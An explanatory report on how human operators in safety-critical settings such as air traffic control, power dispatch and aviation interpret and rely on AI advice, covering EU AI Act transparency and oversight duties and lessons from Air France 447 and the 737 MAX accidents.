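# Transparency and interpretability duties for AI outputs used by human operators in safety-critical settings

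## What does it mean to interpret an AI output and use it appropriately?

Artificial intelligence systems increasingly advise the human operators of dangerous processes, such as pilots, air traffic controllers, clinicians, ships' officers and power plant control room staff. These operators act on the advice, usually without being able to inspect how the system arrived at it. Lawmakers have responded with transparency duties. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret an output and use it appropriately. These are different tasks, and a person can succeed at one while failing at the other.

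### A controller, two aircraft and a turn

Suppose an air traffic controller is watching two airliners at 35,000 feet, one flying north and one flying east, each at 480 knots. They will reach the same point in three minutes. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum separation for controlled traffic as 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The controller's software advises her to turn the eastbound aircraft 20 degrees to the right, so that it passes behind the other.

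If the turn starts at once, the two aircraft pass nearly 6 nautical miles apart (ignoring the time an airliner takes to bank). If it starts thirty seconds later, they pass 4.9 miles apart, which is already too close. Within that half-minute the pilot has to hear the instruction, read it back and begin to turn, so the controller has only seconds to accept or refuse the advice. A ground-based alert would come too late, because it gives at most two minutes' warning, according to SESAR JU, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management. With two minutes left, the same turn would keep the aircraft less than 4 miles apart.

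There is also a third aircraft at the same level, some way to the south-east. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a change of heading that clears one pair of aircraft and brings one of them into conflict with another. The controller might therefore need to know several things before she speaks:

- What does the output say? "20 degrees right" could count from the present heading or from the planned route, and the software may have checked the turn against all traffic or only against the northbound aircraft.
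- Why did the software produce it? Perhaps the turn costs the least fuel, or perhaps the software ruled out a descent because of traffic below.
- How far should she trust it? That depends on how often such advice has proved right, and on whether tonight's traffic and weather resemble the conditions in which anyone tested the software.
- What should she do with it? She could accept, refuse, or order a descent instead. The turn may be perfectly safe and still take the aircraft into a neighbouring sector whose controller has not agreed to it.

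Operators interpret an AI output by working out what it means and why the software produced it. To use it appropriately, they also have to judge how much to trust it and decide what to do, taking into account facts that the software may not have.

### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

In this report, transparency means the availability of the information a given reader needs about what a system does, how well it does it, within which limits, and what its outputs mean. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) adapted an older definition in their technical specification on explainability, replacing "made available" with "communicated". The change matters in a control room because a manual on a company server is available to the controller even if she has never seen it.

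Interpretability is how well a person can work out what an output means and how the system arrived at it. An explanation is information that gives reasons for an output, whether supplied with it or separately. It can be local, covering a single output, or global, covering how the system generally chooses between outputs.

Each of these can exist without the others. For example, a provider (the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) may document its software thoroughly. In training, the controller learns the software's error rate, the meaning of every symbol, and its operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the provider designed it and showed it to work. The system is transparent in this sense, but its advice appears without reasons, and nobody in the room can work out why it recommended turning the eastbound aircraft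 rather than the northbound one.

A much cruder tool might always advise a 20-degree turn for whichever aircraft will pass behind the other. It might display no reasons, and its provider might never have published an error rate. After a week, the controller could still predict its advice and see how the tool arrives at it. ISO/IEC allow for a person to reach an interpretation this way, by observation alone, without anyone expressing an explanation.

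The screen might also show only an explanation, such as "smallest deviation that clears northbound traffic". This reason is readable, but it doesn't show whether the calculation included the third aircraft. A separate program may even have written the line afterwards. ISO/IEC distinguish a rationale, which identifies what affected the system's decision, from a justification, which would be enough to support the decision whether or not the system used it. Their definition of an explanation covers both. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the output, and the controller usually cannot judge this from the screen.

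Disclosing more information does not necessarily help people interpret an AI output. Sheh and Monteath (2018) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that engineers could print every weight and activation of a neural network, which together determine its output. The printout would accurately record the decision process, but it would be useless to a human reader for all but trivial problems.

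Documents define transparency, explainability and interpretability differently, so readers who move between them need some care. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, uses transparency for "what happened", explainability for "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability for "why" it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. Procter and colleagues, who studied software agents that issue instructions to simulated traffic, follow this split and treat transparency as the property that explainability and interpretability support. ISO/IEC define explainability as what lets people comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, which resembles NIST's "why". They use it as an umbrella term that does not include transparency, and concede that the field suffers from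 "a certain terminological inconsistency". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adds "operational explainability" for understandable, usable information on how a system came to its result. A provider could therefore truthfully call its product explainable under one document even if the product did not meet another document's definition. It is safer to check which of the controller's questions the information answers than to rely on the label.

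### Right and wrong advice, followed and refused

Once the controller has interpreted the advice, she either acts on it or does not, and the advice is either right or wrong. The advice is right if the turn keeps the eastbound aircraft clear of all other traffic. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses a name for each of the four combinations, and the table applies those names to the turn.

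| | The controller follows the advice | The controller refuses the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct adherence: the aircraft pass safely | Detrimental overriding: she gives up a good solution and must find another with less time left |
| The advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence: she turns the aircraft towards the third one | Corrective overriding: she catches the error and can look for a safe alternative |

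Appropriate reliance means acting on an output when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. Researchers commonly call following a wrong output over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance. Rejecting a wrong output does not solve the operator's original problem. For example, an air traffic controller who rejects bad advice about two converging airliners still has to work out how to keep them apart.

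A fixed policy of accepting or rejecting all AI advice fails. Suppose the software gives a controller 100 pieces of advice and 90 are right. If she follows all of them, she issues ten bad instructions and her presence has changed nothing. If she rejects all of them, she loses 90 good answers and the seconds she spent reading them, and the results are the same as if she had worked unaided. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) puts this in terms of complementary performance, where a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone, and neither policy can achieve it.

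Following the right number of recommendations does not solve the problem either. If the controller follows 90 of the 100 but picks them at random, her acceptance rate matches the software's accuracy, but on average she follows 9 of the 10 wrong recommendations and refuses 9 of the 90 right ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) bases its definition of reliance on the distinction between how often a person follows advice and how well the person can tell the cases apart.

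People who can interpret an AI output do not always use it appropriately. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI system that combined photographs and technical specifications. They chose cases so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not its two kinds of evidence agreed. Participants followed the advice more when they could see that the photographs and specifications agreed, even though agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. The experiment shows that a display can make people more compliant without making them better at spotting errors. Pricing cars online is very different from separating aircraft, however, so the size of the effect may not be the same there.

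The controller may have been about to turn the eastbound aircraft right anyway, in which case her acceptance shows that she agreed with the advice but is little evidence of whether she relied on it appropriately. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) had participants decide, see the advice and then decide again. A working controller with only seconds to act does not record a decision both before and after seeing the advice, so her reliance cannot be measured this way.

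The other complication is hindsight. Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by its outcome, because nobody knows whether advice was right until afterwards. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time, advised by a system that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who accepts the advice has chosen well, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate when the person defers to whichever party is expected to do better, given what can be known beforehand. Grading by outcome works well enough in experiments, where researchers know the right answers, and it remains the common practice there. For judging a controller after an incident, Fok and Weld's standard seems fairer, and it shifts attention to the information she had at the time.

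### Automation bias and undue distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems that the advice leaves out. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the classic definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which names two kinds of error. In a commission error, the controller orders the turn although the third aircraft is clearly visible on her radar. In an omission error, she misses a converging pair because the software didn't flag it. The table above doesn't cover omission errors because it assumes there is advice to follow or refuse, but for a human operator the absence of advice is also an output.

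The phenomenon is older than modern AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies from aviation and monitoring tasks in which users of conventional automation made both kinds of error. According to the report, people follow bad advice because they overlook signs of an error or regard the system as better than their own judgement. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, also cited in the report, people corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took extra work.

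Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's article on human oversight is the first rule of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They call its definition of automation bias, a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", legally expedient and scientifically simplified. Omission errors therefore fit the wording awkwardly, since the person has only the absence of an output to rely on.

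People can also trust a system too little and reject help that would have been good. Researchers often call this disuse, and *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* pairs it with misuse, in which too much trust leads people to accept erroneous recommendations. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so one can change without the other. A controller who distrusts the software may still follow it because she has no time to do anything else. More trust is not the remedy for disuse. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, summarising earlier work on automation, notes that appropriate reliance depends on understanding what a system can and cannot do.

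False alarms may cause undue distrust, but the evidence is mixed. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of West African upper airspace, warns that frequent false conflict alerts could lead controllers to disregard the system. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts in the United States and found that 47% were false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more alerts or respond more slowly to true ones, and controllers often acted before the alert sounded. A plausible explanation is that they already had their own picture of the traffic and could check the alert against it. The result may not hold where operators have no such independent view.

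### Who reads an explanation

People who ask about the same turn need different explanations. A developer wants to know which inputs contributed to the turn, because they can change the software. A certifying authority needs evidence of how the software behaves across its whole operational design domain, and cares little about this one turn. After a collision or near miss, an accident investigator has months to reconstruct what data the software received and what it displayed. An affected person, such as a passenger or a patient, may want to know whether anyone acted wrongly and whether there is a remedy.

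The human operator has one decision to make, very little time and no power to alter the software, but she has professional knowledge and her own view of the traffic. Her employer, the air navigation organisation, is the deployer, meaning the body that uses the system under its authority. She learns much of what she knows about the software from her employer's training and procedures. The rest of the discussion focuses on her. EASA calls her the "end user" and lists attributes that an explanation for her should have.

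Researchers disagree about how truthful that explanation must be. Sheh and Monteath hold that investigators need the system's true reasons, while the puzzled user of a service robot may be better off with a plausible account that is easy to accept. A controller also needs a brief explanation, but a misleading one could do far more harm in her work. If it omitted the third aircraft, she might accept a turn she would otherwise have refused. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the person can verify the advice. On their view, the software could draw the projected paths of all nearby aircraft so that the controller could see for herself whether the turn is clear, however the software had found it.

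## What does the EU AI Act require, and who owes it to whom?

The AI Act would give little direct help to the air traffic controller with the two converging airliners. In aviation and several other industries, sector-specific EU safety laws replace most of the Act, including Article 13. Article 108 instead obliges the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and reworded Article 2(2), which limits how the Act applies to these industries, but it left aviation's position unchanged.

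The Act can apply in the control room of an electricity network. Suppose software recommends that a dispatcher cut power to one district for twenty minutes to keep a transmission line from overheating. The software company is the provider and the network company is the deployer. The dispatcher is the human operator, for whom the Act has no defined term.

### Which systems the duties cover

Article 13 covers only high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Annex I lists product safety laws, such as those on medical devices. A system that serves as a safety component of a product covered by these laws is high-risk if an outside body must assess the product.

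The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The dispatcher's overload software seems to qualify. A demand forecast on the next screen might not, even if she relies on it just as much, and in that case Article 13 would not entitle her employer to information about it.

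### What the provider must supply

Article 13(1) requires the provider to design and build the system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The type and degree of transparency depend on the other duties that providers and deployers have under the Act. For example, the network company must supervise the software competently, so it needs enough information to do that. The European Commission's *Article 13* page, which reproduces the law as at 27 July 2026, shows no amendment to these requirements.

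Paragraph 2 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear, and that deployers can understand. Paragraph 3 sets their minimum contents. For the dispatcher's software, the items that matter most are:

- the intended purpose of the system;
- the accuracy that the provider measured and that users can expect, along with known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it, such as a heatwave or a failed sensor;
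- known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks to health and safety, including foreseeable misuse;
- "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output";
- "where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately;
- the measures for human oversight, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs.

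The instructions must also deal with more routine matters, such as maintenance, hardware and changes to the system that the provider planned in advance.

The Act does not define "where applicable". A provider could argue that the item on explaining outputs covers only functions the software has, so if the screen never displays reasons, the manual has nothing to describe. This argument is weaker for the item on interpretation, because paragraph 1 requires every high-risk system to be open to interpretation by its deployers. It is hard to see when information that helps them interpret it would be inapplicable, except perhaps when a system acts automatically and gives nobody an output to read. The qualifier applies to the list of what the manual must contain, not to the design duty in paragraph 1.

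### What the dispatcher and her employer are supposed to be able to do

Article 14, on human oversight, deals more directly with the operator. Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's *Article 14* page, also unamended, lists them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies; stay aware of automation bias; interpret the output correctly; disregard or override the output; and intervene or bring the system to a safe stop.

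For the dispatcher, that would mean knowing that the software becomes unreliable when a temperature sensor fails, seeing on her screen that one has failed, and having a way to refuse the recommendation. The duty on automation bias only requires the provider to enable her to "remain aware" of the bias, which a slide in a training course could arguably achieve without changing how often she follows bad advice.

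Article 14 may not even cover the dispatcher. It protects the people to whom the deployer assigns oversight. If the network company assigns oversight to a shift supervisor, the provider must equip the supervisor, while the dispatcher merely acts on what the screen shows. This would follow the article's wording but miss much of its purpose.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the employer's own duties as a deployer. Deployers must take measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions, and must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters in a control room because a dispatcher who understands the advice but needs a manager's signature to refuse it cannot use it appropriately in the time she has. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months where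 they control them, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk within the meaning of the Act. They remain free to decide how to organise their staff for oversight.

Article 4 sets a separate duty on AI literacy among staff in general. Until July 2026 it obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. They now have to take measures that support AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, lists this duty among the safeguards that the amendment weakened or complicated. For the dispatcher the loss is probably small if she oversees the software, because the competence requirement in Article 26 is stricter and the amendment did not change it. The loss matters more if she only uses the software, since Article 4 may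 then be the main provision requiring anyone to teach her about it.

### Explanations for the people affected

The households that lose their electricity might also want an explanation. Article 86 gives people a right to one when a deployer's decision is based on a high-risk system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

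This right would not help the households. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers only systems listed in Annex III, excluding those under point 2, critical infrastructure. Someone refused a loan because of a bank's credit-scoring system may ask for an explanation, but this article gives no such right to someone whose heating fails because a network company followed bad advice. The right also does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they form part of a product, such as a medical device.

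The explanation also differs in content from what the dispatcher needs, because she has to interpret an output before acting on it, while an affected person learns afterwards what part the system played. Even a bank that does not know why the software produced a score of 41 could explain that an officer considered the score alongside the applicant's debts.

| Provision | Who owes the duty | Who benefits | What they receive |
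|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system transparent enough to interpret, and instructions for use |
| Article 14 | Provider | People who oversee the system for the deployer | The means to understand, interpret, override and stop it |
| Article 26 | Deployer | People who oversee the system | Training, authority and support |
| Article 86 | Deployer | People affected by certain decisions | An account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

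### Where information can get lost

Information about the software passes through several parties before it reaches the dispatcher, and some of it may come from the provider's own suppliers. The software company may have bought its forecasting model from another firm, in which case Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This requirement does not cover firms that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. A provider that builds on open components may therefore have to discover their weaknesses itself.

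The provider then decides what to put in the manual. According to Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, deployers receive a selection from the fuller technical documentation that the provider must keep for the authorities. A selection is easier to read and can protect trade secrets, but Schnurr warns that it must keep enough detail to inform the deployer. The Act does not say how much detail is enough.

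An average error rate can mislead an operator. Suppose 5% of the software's recommendations come during heatwaves, when 20% are wrong, and only 2% are wrong the rest of the time. The overall error rate is 2.9%. A dispatcher who has read that figure faces an error rate about seven times as high during a heatwave. Article 13 requires the provider to mention heatwaves if it knows they affect accuracy, but she would learn very little from a statement that "extreme temperatures may reduce performance."

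The next gap is between the network company and its staff. Article 13 names the deployer as the recipient of the instructions, and no provision in Articles 13, 14 or 26 expressly requires the deployer to pass them on. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives that a high-risk system will be in use at the workplace, but this duty doesn't extend to explaining how to interpret its outputs. Schnurr also observes that Article 13 never refers to end users. He infers from its references to interpreting outputs that it must be meant to help the people who act on the deployer's behalf. This seems right, since a company can interpret an output only through its staff. In practice, though, the dispatcher depends on her employer to turn a long manual into training and procedures.

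This gap disappears when one person fills both roles. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease and could herself be a deployer. The provider would then owe transparency directly to the person reading the output. A doctor employed by a hospital, however, would be in the dispatcher's position.

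Information can also go out of date. If the provider retrains the model in March, the dispatcher may still be relying on what she learned about it in January. Schnurr proposes that each new version come with a record of changes that covers risks and limitations as well as features. He also stresses the flow of information from users back to the provider, because users will usually notice a system's failures first. Article 26 requires deployers to report risks and serious incidents to the provider. A pattern of slightly odd recommendations may never become an incident, and the provider will learn of it only if the dispatcher has an easy way to report it and her employer passes the report on.

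### Does "sufficiently transparent" mean reasons for each output?

The largest uncertainty in Article 13 is whether a provider can comply by supplying a good manual and honest performance figures, or whether the system must also give reasons for each recommendation. The duty does not yet apply, so no authority has settled this through enforcement.

Schnurr makes the best case for the manual. He wrote his paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the project, although the views are his own. He distinguishes a broad sense of interpretability, understanding how a system generally works and where it fails, from a narrow one, understanding why it produced a particular output. He concludes that information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and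 limits can generally also satisfy the Act's requirements on interpreting outputs.

Several features of the law support him. Article 13 relies mainly on the instructions for use, and most of their required contents describe the system as a whole. The two items closest to individual outputs are required only "where applicable". According to Recital 72, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), deployers should understand how the system works and what its strengths and limitations are, and the instructions should contain this information.

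Schnurr also has practical reasons. The Act covers everything from recruitment software to power grids, so requiring every system to explain its outputs would include systems that nobody knows how to explain well. He argues that models simple enough for people to follow are typically less accurate, and that methods for explaining complex models afterwards also have limits. The dispatcher would be worse off overall if such a requirement made the software worse at predicting overloads.

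General information can also help with individual decisions more than critics may think. If the dispatcher knows from the manual that the software doesn't account for the cooling effect of wind, they can discount its warnings on windy evenings, even if the screen shows no reasons for them.

The structure of the article supports the stricter reading. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its outputs, and paragraph 2 separately requires instructions. If a manual were always enough, the design duty would add very little. The Act also refers to "technical measures" that help deployers interpret outputs, and Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods". These phrases suggest that the drafters had in mind functions built into the system, rather than a document alone.

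In practice, an accuracy figure in a manual also doesn't help anyone pick out the recommendations that are wrong. Schnurr comes close to conceding this when he proposes that providers base their instructions on model cards, which are standardised summaries of a model's purpose, training and performance. He finds that a complete card can cover the intended purpose, accuracy, technical characteristics and data, but that it can cover the item on interpreting outputs only "possibly to some degree".

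*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) takes the stricter view. It reads Article 13 as covering a system's decision-making logic, and its list of checks includes understandable explanations of individual outputs. But the list also includes telling users that they are dealing with an AI system, which Article 50 covers. The list seems to draw on several sources to describe good transparency, so it is weak evidence of what Article 13 alone requires.

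Günther and colleagues argue more cautiously that "explanation cards" "could help" providers meet Article 13, which concerns the deployer's ability to interpret outputs. They do not claim that the article requires the cards. Providers would attach a card to an individual explanation, stating what a reader may and may not conclude from it. In their medical example, the software attributes part of a 43-year-old patient's low predicted risk to age, and a chart shows that age's contribution to predicted risk rises among older patients. The doctor might conclude that the same patient would have a higher predicted risk if older. For some models the prediction would instead fall, because a change in age also alters the contributions of other factors. The card would show how far the prediction could move, and a very wide range would warn the doctor not to draw that conclusion.

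Giving reasons does not guarantee compliance either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines rankings of the inputs that mattered most to a prediction. When inputs are strongly correlated, as the temperatures of neighbouring power lines would be, retraining the same model can put a different input at the top. The paper argues that a provider relying on such a ranking from a single model does not comply with Article 13(1), because the deployer cannot interpret the output consistently. This is the paper's own legal reading, and no regulator has reviewed it. Even if it is correct, it rules out only one unreliable kind of reason and does not settle whether the law requires reasons at all.

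Schnurr's reading seems the better one as a general rule, because Article 13 does not require reasons for every output. But paragraph 1 does require that people be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and a manual will not always be enough for that. Much depends on whether the system's errors follow a pattern that the operator can recognise. If the overload software fails mainly on windy evenings, good instructions let the dispatcher sort most of the bad advice from the good. If it fails unpredictably, no manual can do that, and she needs information about the specific case. That could be a reason, but it could equally be a confidence level, a warning about a missing sensor reading, or a chart of the predicted load that she can check herself. Schnurr accepts that particular fields may need models that people can follow, or explanations generated afterwards, and recommends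 that guidelines or standards for each field identify where they are needed.

### The missing standards

The harmonised standards meant to supply the technical detail of the AI Act's requirements do not yet exist. The Act states those requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies write the standards at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page, the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 for standards on the high-risk requirements, which include transparency and human oversight. It amended the request in June 2025. In October 2026 Günther and colleagues still described the standards as under development.

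Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). If a future standard accepted performance data and a clear manual, most providers would probably supply only those. If it called for information about each output, they would have to build functions to provide it. The standard could therefore settle much of the dispute over "sufficiently transparent" in practice, although the EU's courts would still have final authority over what the Act means.

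The lack of standards also affects how some products are assessed. Certain product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system may do this only if it has also applied standards, or official common specifications, covering all the Act's requirements for such systems. If none covered transparency or oversight, the manufacturer would need an outside assessor.

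Other documents fill part of the gap. The ISO/IEC technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, offers a shared vocabulary, but it is an international document and following it does not in itself create a presumption of conformity. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guideline on Article 14. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements and deployers' duties.

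### When the duties begin

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The 2026 amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, a delay of sixteen months for the dispatcher's software and twelve for a medical device. Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply from the new dates. The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, so that article has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply, and it is unclear whether anyone can use the right it grants before they do.

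The Commission may now limit the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in products where a product safety law already gives equivalent or better protection. These requirements include the transparency and oversight duties in Articles 13 and 14, whose wording is unchanged. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which systems and requirements are affected, and it may not lower the overall level of protection. This power could affect medical devices, but it does not extend to stand-alone uses such as the dispatcher's software.

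Under Article 111(2), the Act does not apply to providers and deployers of a high-risk system first sold before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. The European Union has clarified that this exemption applies to the system's type and model. So if the software company lawfully sells one copy of its overload software in November 2027, it can sell the same design to other network companies in 2031 without ever complying with Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

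The argument for the delay is that companies could not reasonably prepare. According to the amending regulation's preamble, late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities made the burden heavier than lawmakers had expected, and there was a risk of uneven application across member states. The European Commission, which proposed the change in November 2025, presented it as part of a simple and innovation-friendly approach to the Act. The argument about preparation is especially strong for Article 13, because a provider that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess how an authority would interpret "sufficiently transparent", and rebuilding a control-room display after a wrong guess could be expensive.

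EDRi criticises both the postponement and the amendment's loosening of safeguards. The most obvious drawback of the delay is that human operators will work for longer with systems that the Act does not yet require anyone to make interpretable. The standards may also not be ready by the new dates. Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, reports that the Commission first proposed to link the start of the rules to the availability of compliance support. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so companies know when their duties begin but may again reach that point without knowing exactly what the duties require.

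Missing standards are a good reason to give providers more time, but not to indefinitely exempt designs first sold before the start date. The delay also gave companies sixteen more months to bring Annex III systems under the exemption. How long those systems stay exempt will depend on what counts as a significant change in design. Providers often retrain and update AI software, so a strict interpretation would bring many of these systems under Article 13 fairly quickly, while a lenient one could leave dispatchers using exempt systems for many years.

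## What did aviation learn from automation that crews could not follow?

Pilots struggled with automation they could not follow long before machine learning reached aviation. The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019 are well-documented examples. Engineers had written the rules for the Airbus's flight guidance and stall warning and for the Boeing's trim software, none of which used artificial intelligence. They could work out what each system would do with any given inputs, but the pilots could not do so in the few minutes they had.

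### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a degraded mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to handle the failure.

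The airspeed displays were wrong for about a minute at most. The computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but the pilots' screens showed no message about this. They showed only a changing list of the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed and lost speed, and in less than a minute it was outside its safe flight limits. It stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

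The flight director may have misled the crew. Its green bars, in the centre of each pilot's main display, show how to pitch and bank to follow a chosen path. The autopilot stays off until a pilot switches it back on, but the bars disappeared when the data were bad and came back by themselves when the data seemed good. BEA calculated that they came back four times within 42 seconds of the autopilot disconnecting. Before the failure, they had guided the pilots to hold their cruising altitude. By their second return they indicated a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, and later one of 1,400. Only a short text label on the display identified the change. A pilot could reasonably have taken the bars' return to mean that their guidance was valid again.

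The stall warning, a synthetic voice, sounded briefly at first and later continuously for 54 seconds. For most of that time the bars indicated a climb, although the pilots needed to lower the nose. Nothing on the speed display confirmed the warning, because the speed-limit markings had disappeared along with the protections.

The warning then stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers rejected the readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow. If the pilot lowered the nose, as recovery from a stall requires, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, which silenced it. The warning's behavior probably did not decide the outcome, since BEA believed that recovery was already impossible when the captain returned to the cockpit, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected.

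The co-pilots of Air France 447 may not have followed the flight director bars or even noticed them. They had never practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude, so better displays might not have saved them. The evidence about the stall warning is stronger, because crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss it as false. BEA concluded that other crews might also fail to react to the first, brief warning.

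### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air). To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains that MCAS took the angle from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.

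On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a left-hand sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started just after take-off and did not stop. The two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS responded to a stall that was not happening:

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
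2. The captain pulled back on the control column. This would normally have interrupted the movement, but Boeing had disabled that cut-out while MCAS was active.
3. The captain pressed the electric trim switches on the column, which stopped MCAS and brought the nose back up.
4. Five seconds after he released the switches, MCAS started again, because the sensor reading was still too high.

The captain kept control through repeated activations, then handed over to the first officer without telling him how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little each time, and the shortfall built up until pulling back with more than 100 pounds of force could not hold the nose up. All 189 people on board died. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019. KNKT also links that accident to the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor.

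Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight, and survived. MCAS activated 12 times in the three minutes and 40 seconds they took to settle on switching off the electric trim and trimming by hand. A third pilot in the cockpit helped by pointing out that the aircraft was diving. In the maintenance log, the crew reported the speed and altitude disagreements but not the stick shaker or the trim problem, so the next crew had no warning of either.

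### Manuals, displays and assumed reactions

Missing documentation was part of the problem. Neither the pilots' manuals for the 737 MAX nor their training mentioned MCAS. Boeing had proposed leaving it out in 2016, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked automatically in the background, that crews would not expect to encounter it in normal flight, and that an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser covered any fault. US rules also exclude from the manual information that is not directly related to airworthiness or not under the crew's control. The procedure was the weak point, because a runaway stabiliser moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed and then started again. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS had little reason to connect its behaviour with a runaway stabiliser. KNKT concluded that the omission made the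 fault harder to diagnose. This kind of failure can be remedied fairly cheaply with a description in the manual and a session in the simulator.

Pilots need a display, not just a manual, to know when a sensor is faulty. The 737 MAX was meant to show an "AOA DISAGREE" alert when its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. This alert had been standard on new aircraft of the previous 737 generation since 2006. By mistake, the MAX's software activated it only if the airline had also bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator, and only about 20% of airlines had. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020.

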